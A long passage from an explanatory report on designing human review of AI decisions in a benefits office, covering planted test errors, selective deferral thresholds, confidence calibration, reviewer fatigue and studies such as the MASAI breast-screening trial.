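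At the earlier rate of €2 per unit, the benefits office would pay €50 for each plant caught, or about €5,000 a month, compared with almost €2 million for the same effort under accuracy-based pay. If the AI's error rate then fell to 0.1%, the same €5,000 would keep the clerks checking at half effort, but they would catch only five real errors a month instead of 25. The bonus per real error caught would therefore rise from €200 to €1,000.

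In the model, clerks would work just as hard if the office planted half as many errors and doubled the bonus. The low-prevalence effect is a reason not to make this change, because people miss more errors when errors seem rare, and planting fewer would make them seem rarer.

The model also assumes that reviewers never change a correct decision, but the bonus would reward clerks for objecting to anything suspicious. If a file had a one-in-ten chance of being a plant, flagging it would be worth €5 on average, whatever happened to the applicant. The office would need to deduct money for wrongful overrides. People have found loopholes in simpler bonuses, and Yin and colleagues tested their scheme only in simulations, with reviewers who respond to the bonus as the model predicts or somewhat less strongly.

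### What plants miss, and the harm they can do

An office can plant only the kinds of error it knows about. Chen and Howe describe an earlier experiment in which people searched luggage for guns, which appeared in 1% of the images. Adding a water bottle as a second target in 44% of the images did not help them find the guns. If a software update made the AI misread weekly wages as monthly ones, planting older kinds of error might do equally little to help clerks notice.

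Reusing real mistakes makes the planted errors more natural, but too few are available. Clerks who catch 20% of the AI's 50 monthly errors provide 120 examples a year. An office that plants 200 errors a month would have to show each one almost twice a month, and clerks would soon remember them. After the supplier's improvement, the number of examples would fall to 24 a year. The collection also leaves out errors that every clerk misses, so clerks could score well on planted errors and still miss these. Managers who relied on the score would then have the false assurance described in the underload objection.

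Clerks may also learn to recognise plants by other signs. Suppose they could pick out a third of them at a glance. Among the remaining files, the share of plants would fall from 2% to about 1.3%, and at the same bonus, effort would fall from a half to about a third. If clerks could recognise every plant before doing any work, the bonus would give them no reason to check anything else. Yin and colleagues reply that a good plant should be recognisable only to someone who has checked the AI's answer. The office would therefore have to choose false figures carefully. If it changed a monthly income of €1,900 to €1,895, a careful clerk might reasonably let it pass, but a clerk would spot €19,000 without opening the payslip.

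A planted error can hurt someone if the office fails to remove it. Suppose planting raises the catch rate from 20% to 30%, for planted and real errors alike. This spares five more people a month a wrong decision, but the clerks approve 140 of the 200 planted errors. If the office failed to withdraw one in 28 of those, it would wrong five people, as many as it had helped. Planting errors in copies of closed cases, kept apart from the system that sends letters and payments, is safer than altering decisions on live applications.

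Planting errors may also damage trust between clerks and managers, especially if low scores lead to discipline. Announcing the plants should reduce that risk, and participants in Chen and Howe's experiments seem to have found more targets even though they knew about the plants. The office can still tell clerks the truth about each planted case and their scores. False feedback is harder to defend, because clerks who discovered that their 40% miss rate was invented would have good reason to ignore the next figure, even if it was real.

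## How selective deferral chooses the cases people see

Under selective deferral, AI decides the cases it is confident about and passes the rest to people. Like planting errors, this makes mistakes more common in the clerks' queue, but it does so by removing cases rather than adding them.

For each application, the model produces a decision and a confidence score, which is meant to be the probability that the decision is right. The office's software puts the decision into effect if the score is above a threshold and sends the file to a clerk if it is below. A later section discusses whether the law allows decisions above the threshold to go unreviewed.

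### Chow's rule

The right threshold depends on the cost of errors and reviews. Suppose an uncorrected error costs L, a review costs r, and the reviewer always gets the answer right. If an AI decision has a probability q of being wrong, letting it stand costs q × L on average, and deferring it costs r. Deferral is therefore cheaper when

q > r/L

This is Chow's rule, which *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow. If c stands for r/L, the AI should decide a case only when its confidence exceeds 1 − c. When c is 0.2, the threshold is 0.8, and it makes no difference whether the confidence is 0.88 or 0.96, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out. The cost of review can also vary from case to case, as in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023). A 30-page file takes longer to check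 than a two-page one, so the AI should need less confidence to decide it without review.

In the benefits office, a 2.4-minute review costs €1. If an uncorrected error costs €20,000, as in an earlier example, c is 0.00005. Clerks should then review every decision with a confidence below 99.995%, which would probably be most decisions.

But real clerks make mistakes. If they catch a share h of the AI's errors and overturn a share f of its correct decisions, a review removes q × h errors on average and adds (1 − q) × f. It is worth its cost when

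q > (f + c) / (h + f)

For clerks who catch half the errors and overturn 0.5% of correct decisions, the right-hand side is 1%. The office should therefore let any decision with more than 99% confidence stand, even though a review costs only €1 and an error costs €20,000. This limit would barely change if reviews were free, because it comes almost entirely from wrongful overrides.

### Coverage and selective risk

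Coverage is the share of cases the AI decides alone, and selective risk is its error rate on those cases. Lowering the threshold raises coverage and usually raises selective risk. The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage for every threshold. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) describes the area under this curve as a popular summary of how well a system selects. The area is roughly the average selective risk across all levels of coverage, so lower is better.

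*Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) reports such a curve for a small language model that got 89 of 1,218 test prompts wrong (7.3%). The most confident 80% of its answers contained 25 errors, and the most confident 35% contained none. The least confident fifth therefore contained 64 of the 89 errors. The area under the curve was 0.013, compared with about 0.003 for a perfect ranking of the same answers and about 0.073 for a random one.

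The curve describes only the decisions the AI keeps. It does not show how many of the deferred errors people then correct.

### A tenth of the files

Suppose the benefits office defers the 1,000 decisions with the lowest confidence, which contain 35 of the month's 50 errors. Coverage is 90%, and selective risk is 15 errors in 9,000, or 0.17%. Suppose also that the clerks' catch rate rises from 50% to 70% because errors are now more common in their queue, and that they still overturn 0.5% of the correct decisions they see.

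| | All 10,000 decisions reviewed | 1,000 least certain reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Errors before the clerks | 50 | 35 |
| Error prevalence | 0.5% | 3.5% |
| Errors that no clerk sees | 0 | 15 |
| Catch rate | 50% | 70% |
| Errors caught | 25 | 24.5 |
| Correct decisions overturned | 50 | 5 |
| Wrong decisions at the end of the month | 75 | 30 |
| Hours of review | 400 | 40 |

The clerks catch about 25 errors whether they review every decision or only the deferred ones, but deferral requires a tenth of the reviews. They also overturn far fewer correct decisions, because they see far fewer of them. With deferral, they could overturn up to 2.5% of the correct decisions they see before creating more errors than they remove, compared with 0.25% when they review everything.

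In general, deferral catches more errors than full review if

share of errors deferred × new catch rate > old catch rate

If 70% of errors are deferred and clerks used to catch 50% of all errors, they must now catch more than 71% of the deferred ones to improve on the old total, so the office in the table falls just short. If they used to catch only 20%, catching 29% of the deferred errors is enough. If they used to catch more than 70%, deferral will catch fewer errors than before even if clerks find every error in the deferred files.

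The assumed rise in the catch rate is consistent with the low-prevalence effect. In the earlier signal detection model, with a d' of 2 and a miss 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the catch rate at the optimal threshold rises from 62% to 90% when prevalence rises from 0.5% to 3.5%. However, the share of correct decisions the clerk flags also rises, from 4.5% to 24%. The model also assumes that deferred files are as easy to judge as any others. The next section covers how people actually perform on deferred cases.

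### Learning to defer

A confidence threshold does not account for who receives the case. Suppose the AI is 90% confident about an applicant with a smudged payslip, which a clerk would read correctly only 85% of the time. It is 98% confident about a foreign pension, but a clerk who handles such pensions every week is right 99.5% of the time. A threshold of 95% would send the payslip to the clerk and leave the pension to the AI, when the opposite would be more accurate.

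Learning to defer is a family of methods that take the person into account. As Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, set out, the system learns both to answer and to choose who answers. In training, it incurs a loss of 1 whenever the chosen party is wrong and 0 otherwise. The best policy is to defer a case when

probability that the person is right ≥ probability that the AI is right

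To estimate the left-hand side, the office needs past files that record both the clerk's own answer and the correct one. Such data are scarce when the AI is very reliable. It makes 600 errors a year, so if clerks catch half of them, the office gets only 300 examples of a person being right where the AI was wrong, spread over many kinds of mistake. A policy fitted to one clerk may also work badly for another.

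An office can also defer only part of a case to a person. Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, applied this idea to about 3,400 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. A language model assessed ten aspects of each paper, and a selection rule chose which assessments to replace with a human reviewer's. They predicted the papers' final scores about as well with 20–30% of the human input as with all of it. A benefits clerk might check only the income figure in a file whose other details are clear. That would save time but make the clerk less likely to notice a mistake elsewhere in the file.

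### Ranking errors and estimating their probability

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 90% of the decisions it makes with 90% confidence are correct. It discriminates if wrong decisions tend to get lower confidence scores than correct ones. *CALIBER* (2026) notes that a model can be well calibrated on average without discriminating. If the benefits AI were right 99.5% of the time and gave every decision a confidence of 99.5%, it would be perfectly calibrated, but its scores wouldn't help choose which files people review.

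A model can also overestimate what it can solve. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra choose open conjectures in geometry and estimate its chance of resolving each. For the 87 that were clearly stated and still open, its average estimate was 62%, but it resolved only nine, or 10%. Its ranking was still useful, since the 17 conjectures with the highest estimates included four of the nine successes.

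An office that always defers the 1,000 least certain files needs only a good ranking of files by certainty, but one that applies Chow's rule also needs accurate probabilities, at least near the threshold. According to *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010), Fumera and colleagues showed that the rule performs poorly when the probabilities are substantially wrong, and proposed separate thresholds for different classes. The benefits office could set one threshold for grants and another for refusals, which also differ in how much harm an error does.

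The AUROC, a common measure of ranking, is the probability that a randomly chosen correct decision has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 for a random ranking and 1 for a perfect one. If the scores of correct and wrong decisions follow bell curves of the same width, and 35 of the 50 errors fall in the least certain tenth of decisions, the AUROC is about 0.90.

That is at the top of the range in *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), which tested fast models that judge which of two answers is better. For two of these models, the AUROC for detecting their own errors ranged from 0.71 to about 0.90 across five benchmarks. With an AUROC of 0.71, the 1,000 benefits decisions the model was least certain about would contain only about 15 of the 50 errors. Even clerks who caught all 15 would correct fewer errors than clerks who read every decision and caught half the errors, although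 they would also overturn far fewer correct decisions.

A system's accuracy is a poor guide to how well its stated confidence separates its wrong answers from its right ones. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, tested 16 AI systems on 750 clinical audits, in which the AI answers a question about a patient's record and states its confidence. GPT-5.4 was right 72.8% of the time and Sonnet 5 72.5%. Reaching 76% with human help required people to review 39.2% of the cases for GPT-5.4 but only 29.6% for Sonnet 5. An office that chose between them by accuracy alone could have about a third more cases to review.

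ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, found a similar mismatch among 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They used the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which penalises both poor calibration and poor discrimination. The most accurate model did not have the best score, and five models did worse than if they had guessed at random and admitted it. One of the most recently released models was the worst. The 200 questions were deliberately awkward, and a quarter of them were unanswerable without inside knowledge, so the models may do better on ordinary files.

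### Confident errors

In the benefits office, the AI is confident in 15 wrong decisions a month, so they take effect without a clerk seeing them. Clerks can't correct these errors by reviewing their own cases more carefully.

The share of errors made with high confidence varies greatly between models. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tested models from six companies on 41 questions about invented financial documents, asking each question three times. When given only the relevant documents, GPT-5.6 Sol stated a confidence of at least 90 out of 100 for all 123 of its answers, and 21 of them were wrong. Deferring only answers with a confidence below 90 would therefore have sent none of its errors to a human reviewer. The same rule would have deferred 26 answers from Anthropic's Fable 5, including eight of its 13 errors.

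When the relevant documents were mixed in with many others, 72% of the six models' wrong answers came with a confidence of 80 or more. The share fell to about half after a provisional regrading accepted some answers originally marked wrong, so the exact figure is uncertain.

*Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) found a similar contrast when models predicted whether they would refuse a request. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made 85.4% of its predictions with the highest confidence, and 98.3% of those were right. GPT-5.2 made 80% of its errors at the highest confidence.

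An AI can be more confident when it is wrong than when it is right. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026) asked six models to match three short texts to their writers' ages. For five of the models, confidence was unrelated to accuracy or was higher when they were wrong. The study can't show how often this happens, because it used only three texts, chosen for styles that belied their writers' ages. But several of the models took a formal style as a sign of an older writer and were confident in their wrong answers. A self-employed applicant's accounts could mislead the benefits AI in the same way if they look like an employee's payslips.

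All these models erred far more often than the benefits AI does. A very reliable system might be better at ranking its decisions by how likely they are to be wrong. But its remaining mistakes might also be mostly ones that show no sign of being wrong, since a supplier can find and fix the others more easily.

### Unfamiliar cases

A threshold that works on one set of cases may fail on another. *To Jev or Not to Jev* describes a test in which a fast model passed its least certain judgements to a stronger one. The researchers set the threshold on a sample of 30% of the prompts and applied it to the rest. On one benchmark, the sample happened to be easier than the remaining prompts. With the weakest of the fast models, the system deferred only 16% of cases and its accuracy fell 17 percentage points short. With another, it deferred none. The researchers conclude that setting a threshold takes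 a few hundred labelled cases of the kind the system will meet. The benefits office would need many more, because 300 of its files would contain only one or two errors.

Confidence can also become uninformative when the task changes. In *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (2026), small language models passed their least certain cases to larger ones. Confidence identified the errors that the larger model would correct with an average AUROC of 0.71 on one multilingual benchmark and 0.61 on another, but only 0.51 on a multilingual reasoning test, hardly better than chance. On that test, even among the fifth of answers in which the small models were most confident, 63% to 86% were wrong.

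The faulty update in the earlier example, which made the benefits AI read weekly wages as monthly ones, could have the same effect. The AI would probably be fully confident in its misreadings because every payslip would be legible. The 60 extra errors a day would then bypass the clerks, who might have noticed the pattern if they had still been reading every file.

### When staffing sets the threshold

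An office whose clerks have time to review 1,000 files a month may set the threshold so that 1,000 files fall below it. Suppose one clerk leaves and the rest have time for only 500. On the bell curves that gave an AUROC of 0.90, the 500 least certain files would contain about 28 errors, so 22 errors would go unreviewed instead of 15.

Halving the reviews might be reasonable even if seven fewer errors reach the clerks. But by leaving the post vacant, the manager also decides, perhaps unknowingly, how certain the AI must be for a refusal to take effect without review. A fixed quota also doesn't adjust when cases get harder. If new application forms doubled the AI's errors, the clerks would still see 1,000 files, and many of the extra errors would get through. A threshold based on costs would send the clerks more files that month, provided the AI's confidence fell as it should.

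### Reviewers who tire or change

Most methods of learning to defer treat a person's accuracy as fixed, but several recent ones let it vary. In *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams*, Kaza, Le Ny and Mahajan (2025) assume that people do worse as they receive more cases. For each case they calculate a referral index, the expected loss if the AI decides minus the expected loss if a person decides at a given workload. They prove that, for any workload w, it is best to refer the w cases with the highest index. The system then compares all permitted values of w. In an experiment with a simulated radar screen, human-AI teams did significantly better with this policy than with one that set the workload without looking at the individual cases.

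Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, also account for the order in which cases arrive. In their model, a person's accuracy rises briefly during a warm-up and then falls along an S-shaped curve towards a floor. Only deferred cases add to the person's fatigue. Through trial and error, the system learns when deferring a difficult case is worth the added fatigue.

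They measured accuracy averaged over different divisions of work between person and AI. On a standard image-recognition test, their method scored 74.0, compared with 71.0 for the best of four existing methods. The gap was 5.0 points when the simulated person tired quickly and each method had trained on that pattern, but 0.8 points when the person hardly tired.

These tests used simulated people. One test used a fatigue curve from a study of radiologists whose detection fell from 78% to 66% over 100 mammograms. But the breast-screening specialists in England showed no decline over 200 cases. If an office assumed its clerks tired like the radiologists when they were more like the specialists, it would withhold files from clerks who could still judge them well.

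Mou and colleagues' system learns from the timing of a person's past successes and failures, and from whether the person got recently deferred cases right, rather than assuming a particular curve. They tested it with simulated people whose accuracy followed that of three real image annotators. The person and AI together were 93.7% to 94.8% accurate, compared with 90.4% to 93.9% under ordinary learning to defer. The gains were similar when the researchers replayed the annotators' real answers, although the smallest gain was too small to distinguish from chance. On chest X-rays, the average AUROC rose from 0.79 to 0.84, but the researchers had exaggerated the changes in the simulated radiologist's performance to make the methods easier to compare.

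Withholding all feedback about the person's recent answers lowered performance on the image test by at most 0.36 percentage points. Most of the benefit on that test came from knowing the usual pattern of the session. An office could get some of that benefit by sending clerks fewer files late in the afternoon. Feedback mattered more when the person departed from the usual pattern. A benefits office rarely has such feedback, though planted errors could supply some. Mou and colleagues warn that records of this kind could also be used to monitor individual workers.

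*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) allows the skills and availability of several experts to change while the system is learning.

### Too little work as well as too much

None of these deferral methods explicitly models a person who does worse because they have too few cases. Zhang and colleagues' model comes closest, because it includes a warm-up period in which the person is less accurate until they have handled a few files. But the warm-up depends on the total number of files handled so far, so an hour of waiting between two files has no effect. Their system also sets a minimum number of deferred cases, but only to achieve a chosen division of work. Kaza and colleagues mention in a footnote that a designer may want to rule out low workloads, but they don't model the effects of those workloads.

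A system that tracks the person's recent record could make underload worse. If a clerk's accuracy fell because hardly any files were arriving, the system would rate the clerk as less reliable and send even fewer. Mou and colleagues describe a related problem in which a system defers too rarely to detect that the person has recovered. They suggest deferring a case occasionally to check.

Older research on scheduling work for human operators considers both underload and overload. *Scheduling a Human Channel* (2018) assumes that performance suffers when the operator is busy for too small or too large a share of the time, and it plans work and rest to keep that share between two limits. *Optimal Remote Estimation Over Use-Dependent Packet-Drop Channels* (2016) makes a similar assumption about people who track targets with drones. Both rely on the Yerkes-Dodson law, a version of the inverted U.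 The remedies in this literature, however, often address only overload. *Mixed Human-Robot Team Surveillance* (2013) inserts idle time when the operator has been too busy, and *Channels, Remote Estimation and Queueing Systems With A Utilization-Dependent Component* (2019) describes a policy that holds back new tasks until the operator's recent workload has fallen far enough.

A designer could combine the two approaches by adding a minimum workload to a deferral system, but this is difficult when the AI is very reliable. If the system defers 1,000 files over 20 working days, one clerk would review 50 a day, which takes two hours at 2.4 minutes each. Filling the rest of the day with files the AI is sure about would lower the error prevalence again. Once the supplier has cut the AI's errors to 10 a month, even a perfect ranking could not raise the prevalence among 1,000 files above 1%. To keep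 it at 3.5%, the office could defer at most about 285 files a month, or 14 a day. The clerk could spend longer on each file, but would need other work for most of the day.

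## How people perform on the cases AI defers

Calculations about selective deferral usually assume that people judge a deferred case as well as they would if there were no AI. Researchers often build the same assumption into their tests by collecting answers from people and from an AI separately, then calculating how accurate the two would have been together. But a clerk who receives a deferred file knows that the AI was unsure about it, which may change how the clerk reads it.

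### What the deferral message changes

In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021), Bondi, Koster and colleagues tested how people perform on the cases AI defers, using photographs from automatic wildlife cameras in the Serengeti. About seven in ten of these photographs show no animal, because heat or wind set off the camera. The researchers built a system that sorted empty photographs from the rest and deferred about 1% of all photographs to people. They estimated that this would cut the human work from 302 hours a month to about three.

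The researchers then showed 198 people 80 of the deferred photographs, chosen so that the AI was right about half of them, and varied the message beside each one. Participants judged 58.4% correctly with no message and 61.9% when told only that the AI had deferred. Across all the messages, showing the AI's prediction lowered accuracy from 60.2% to 57.8%.

Bondi and colleagues suggest that people took the deferral message as a sign that a photograph was difficult and concentrated harder, though they recommend recording response times to check. They explain that the predictions did harm because participants already tended to agree with the AI when it was right, which left correct predictions less room to raise accuracy than wrong ones had to lower it. Seeing the prediction alone raised accuracy by 5.1 percentage points on the photographs the AI got right and lowered it by 8.7 points on those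 it got wrong.

Deferral works best if people are good at the cases the AI gets wrong. In this experiment, people and the AI tended to fail on the same photographs. Without seeing a prediction, participants were right about 66.3% of the photographs that the AI classified correctly, but only 50.5% of those it got wrong, which is no better than guessing. Individual volunteers who had labelled the whole collection were right about 96% of the time. They were different people, and the experiment's 80 photographs were unusually difficult, but the gap shows that people's average accuracy can be a very misleading forecast of their accuracy on deferred cases.

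The benefits office could make the same mistake. In the earlier example, it deferred 1,000 files containing 35 errors, and the clerks caught 70% of those errors. If the errors were as hard for clerks as for the AI, the catch rate might be only 20%. The clerks would then correct seven errors and overturn about five correct decisions, leaving 48 wrong decisions a month, compared with 50 without clerks.

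Bondi and colleagues don't expect their exact results to hold for other kinds of data or for people with more expertise. Two specialists who worked with the Serengeti photographs also did better when they knew the AI had deferred, but the messages affected each of them somewhat differently. An office would therefore have to test the wording of its own messages.

### When the AI answers only part of the question

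The Serengeti experiment had one question per photograph. An AI that assesses several aspects of a case can answer some questions and defer on others. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 259 clinicians in nine US states, nearly all of whom practised hospital medicine.

The clinicians read written cases, based on real hospital records, and decided how to treat patients with acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have any combination of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), or none of them. Each condition has its own standard treatment, so the clinicians made three decisions per patient. The AI gave each condition a score from 0 to 100. A score of 50 or more meant that the patient probably had the condition.

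Every clinician treated nine patients, the first three without AI. For the other six, 125 clinicians saw all the AI's scores. The remaining 134 saw only the scores that the researchers judged helpful, and where a score was hidden, they saw a message that the model "defers to you". To study people's reactions separately from the AI's skill at choosing what to defer, the researchers used the known diagnoses to pick which scores to hide. They hid 28 of 135 predictions, and about 90% of those 28 were wrong, a better selection than any real system could make.

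The results for those 28 predictions were:

| | No AI | AI's prediction shown | AI defers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Needed treatments withheld | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Correct diagnoses | 63% | 53% | 62% |
| Conditions missed | 39% | 44% | 46% |

Seeing the mostly wrong predictions led clinicians to give more unneeded treatments and withhold more needed ones. Deferral removed the increase in unneeded treatments, but clinicians still withheld 42% of the needed ones, significantly more than the 31% they withheld without AI. Jabbour and colleagues point out that undertreating this condition may do more harm than overtreating it.

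The evidence on diagnosis is more favourable to deferral. Diagnostic accuracy, the main outcome the researchers named in advance, almost returned to its level without AI. Clinicians missed more conditions when the AI deferred than when they worked without it (46% against 39%), but the researchers do not mark that rise as statistically significant. The fall in correct treatment decisions from 62% to 55% could also be due to chance, so the firmest finding is the one on withheld treatment.

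Jabbour and colleagues offer two explanations. Clinicians may have taken a deferral to mean that the patient did not have the condition, even though they had to confirm beforehand that the AI "may or may not believe the patient has the condition". Alternatively, the conditions with a visible score may have come to mind more easily, so clinicians attributed the patient's breathing trouble to those and neglected the deferred one. The experiment did not test either explanation. Everyone treated the unaided patients first, so tiredness or practice could have affected the comparison, although the survey took most people only about 20 minutes.

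Experience with such tools may help. The share of needed treatments withheld was 13 percentage points higher with deferral than without AI among the 181 clinicians who had never used one in their work, and two points higher among the 78 who had. But the experienced group was also older and included more physicians, and the study was too small to compare such groups reliably.

A benefits AI might read an applicant's wages and rent with confidence but defer on a foreign pension. If clerks react as the clinicians did, some will leave out the pension because the screen shows figures for everything else. The office could require clerks to enter an amount for every deferred item, even if it is zero. That would at least keep an omission from looking like a completed check, though neither experiment tested it.

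The AI's deferred answers are wrong much less often in the benefits example than in either experiment. Almost all the hidden predictions in the clinicians' study were wrong, as were half of those in the Serengeti experiment. Hiding the AI's answers protects people from bad advice, but a reliable system gives little bad advice even when it is unsure. In the benefits office, 96.5% of the deferred decisions are right, so clerks who decided those files without seeing the AI's answers would have to be right more often than that to improve on it. If they were right 95% of the time, they would make 50 errors in the 1,000 deferred files, where the AI had made 35.

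### Measuring where people do better than the AI

An office can choose what to defer by measuring how people perform at each level of the AI's confidence. In their fact-checking research, Agarwal and colleagues do this with a function they call V(x). Suppose the AI puts the probability that a statement is true at x, and that its probabilities are accurate. V(x) is the share of such statements that people classify correctly after seeing x. If the AI decides alone, it calls the statement true when x is above 0.5 and false when it is below, so it is right with probability max(x, 1 − x). The AI should therefore decide whenever

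V(x) < max(x, 1 − x)

and people should decide the rest.

The economists call V a sufficient statistic because it is all the designer needs to know about people's behaviour. If people try less hard when the AI is confident, or trust themselves too much, V already reflects that. The designer can therefore predict the results of many arrangements without testing each one. This assumes that the AI's message affects people's accuracy only through the probability it conveys, and not through its wording. The Serengeti experiment is a reason to doubt that this always holds.

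To estimate V, Agarwal and colleagues had 1,501 people judge 30 statements each and took the AI's probabilities, x, from OpenAI's GPT-4o. When the AI was completely unsure (x = 0.5), people were right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for the AI. People did worse than the AI when x was below 0.33 or above 0.69, so the best policy was to let the AI decide those cases and people decide the rest.

They then tested the predictions on 2,000 other people, who each judged statements under several arrangements:

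| Who decides | Correct |
|---|---|
| People, without the AI's probability | 68.9% |
| People, with the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| AI when confident, people otherwise, without its probability | 74.7% |
| AI when confident, people otherwise, with its probability | 74.9% |

Predictions from the first experiment were within 1.6 percentage points of all the results that involved people. Splitting the work beat both people with AI and AI alone. It also took an average of 20 seconds of human time per statement, compared with 45 when people judged everything with the AI's help.

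Replacing the AI's judgement with people's on the uncertain statements raised overall accuracy by 1.6 points, which is good evidence that people can improve on the AI in deferred cases. Showing people the AI's probability on those statements made no detectable difference. A probability close to one half contains little information, which may be why it neither helped much nor misled people as the firm predictions in the Serengeti did.

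The improvement was small partly because the deferred statements were hard for people too. Participants who never saw the AI's probabilities did slightly better overall than the model had predicted. Agarwal and colleagues think this is probably because the statements the AI was sure about were also easier for people, so the policy removes the cases people would have done best on.

The participants were members of the public who could search the internet, and the AI was wrong about a quarter of the time. Estimating V is much harder for a benefits AI that is rarely wrong. If the office wanted to know whether clerks do better than the AI on decisions it makes with 99% confidence, it would need about 1,500 files with known right answers at that confidence level alone to measure the clerks' accuracy to within half a percentage point.

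### One reader or two in Swedish breast screening

The much larger Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) took place in Sweden's national breast screening programme. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women either to the usual procedure, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to one in which an AI helped determine how many radiologists read each one.

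In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues had an AI give each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists saw the score, and for scores of 8 to 10 they could also see marks on suspicious areas after first looking without them. The researchers hoped to benefit from the effect of prevalence, expecting that radiologists who knew the risk would raise fewer false alarms on low-risk examinations and miss fewer cancers on high-risk ones.

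Cancer was much more common at higher scores. Among the first 40,000 women in the AI group, radiologists found one cancer in every 14 examinations with a score of 10, one in 212 with a score of 8 or 9, and one in about 5,000 with a score of 7 or less.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that radiologists found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the other group, with no significant rise in false positives. The AI group required 44.2% fewer readings (61,248, compared with 109,692 in the other group).

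Some cancers that screening finds might never have caused harm, so finding more of them doesn't prove that screening has improved. The trial's main outcome was therefore the number of interval cancers, which screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next screening or within two years of the last one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, published by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues in January 2026, reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial ruled out an increase of 20% or more, the limit the researchers had set in advance. Screening detected 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the other, and correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer in both.

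MASAI is strong evidence that an AI's scores can direct human attention without making results worse. It did not test full deferral, because a radiologist still read every examination. If the AI alone had cleared those it scored 1 to 7, the radiologists in the interim analysis could have skipped 30,464 examinations, about two-thirds of all the readings in the AI group. But they would also have missed at least some of the six cancers they found in those examinations, out of 244 cancers found in total.

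In earlier retrospective studies with the same version of the AI, examinations with a score of 10 contained 87–90% of the cancers found at screening but only 45% of the interval cancers, which screening had missed. The radiologists in MASAI also had information that the AI lacked. About a quarter of their recalls for further tests among women with scores of 1 to 9 were because the woman had reported a symptom, such as a lump.

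Another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, came closer to removing human readers. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, reports that AI alone detected about as many cancers in that trial as standard reading. The review advises against averaging ScreenTrustCAD with MASAI because the two trials addressed different questions.

MASAI changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the scores and how much from the marks. Radiologists in the AI group also had instructions to recall women in the highest 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. All reading took place at one centre, where 14 of the 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience in breast imaging. Lång and colleagues warn that radiologists could come to rely too much on the AI if studies show it to be safe.

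The benefits office would not save work this way. Swedish radiologists did fewer readings because most examinations had one reader instead of two, but the office already has only one clerk per file. If it kept that clerk and added a second for the 1,000 least certain files, review would take 440 hours a month instead of 400. To save time, it would have to shorten or drop the check on high-confidence decisions, and MASAI tested neither.

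### A queue of only hard cases

Deferral also changes the clerk's job. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a German study, describes radiologists' work as a repetitive task in which they interpret hundreds of images a week, most of them without signs of cancer. Removing the easy cases could relieve that monotony, but it could also deprive people of the rest those cases give them.

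There is slight evidence that deferral makes work feel harder. Clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study rated the difficulty of cases at an average of 1.27 on a four-point scale when the AI deferred, compared with 1.17 when they had no AI. This small difference in a short survey does not show that deferral tires people out. Participants in the Serengeti experiment may have concentrated harder on deferred photographs, but they only had to do so for 20 to 30 minutes. Neither study can show how a clerk would cope with a full day of deferred files.

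Hard files also take longer. If each deferred file needs 12 minutes instead of 2.4, the 1,000 files take 200 hours a month instead of 40. That is still half the time the office now spends reviewing every file. But if a manager had staffed the queue for 40 hours, the clerks would be under severe time pressure, even though deferral had cut their caseload by 90%.

A clerk who sees only doubtful files may also lose a sense of what an ordinary one looks like. If every file has something odd about it, irregular wages or a missing document might start to seem suspicious, or might start to seem normal. Suppose clerks became more suspicious and overturned 3% of correct decisions instead of 0.5%. They would spoil 29 decisions a month in the deferred queue while correcting 24 or 25. The experiments on rare targets make such a drift plausible, but the deferral studies described here did not follow people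 long enough to detect it. Most of those studies also left in the easy cases. Half of the clinicians' AI-assisted patients had no deferred condition, and the Swedish radiologists still read low-risk mammograms.

Skill on routine cases may fade too, as Bainbridge warned about plant operators. MASAI could not measure this well, because its radiologists would have stayed in practice. Before each session, the radiologist rolled a die to decide whether to read for the AI group or the control group, so on average half of their sessions were ordinary double reading without AI.

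A benefits office that deferred a tenth of its files would give its clerks no such practice, and anyone it hired later might never decide a routine application. If a faulty update forced the office to switch the AI off, those clerks would face 9,000 files a month of a kind they had hardly seen. The office could borrow the Swedish arrangement and have each clerk spend some days deciding a random mix of files without AI. MASAI used random assignment to make a fair comparison, not to preserve skills, so we can only guess how many such days a clerk would need.

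## Deciding before seeing the AI's answer, and auditing samples

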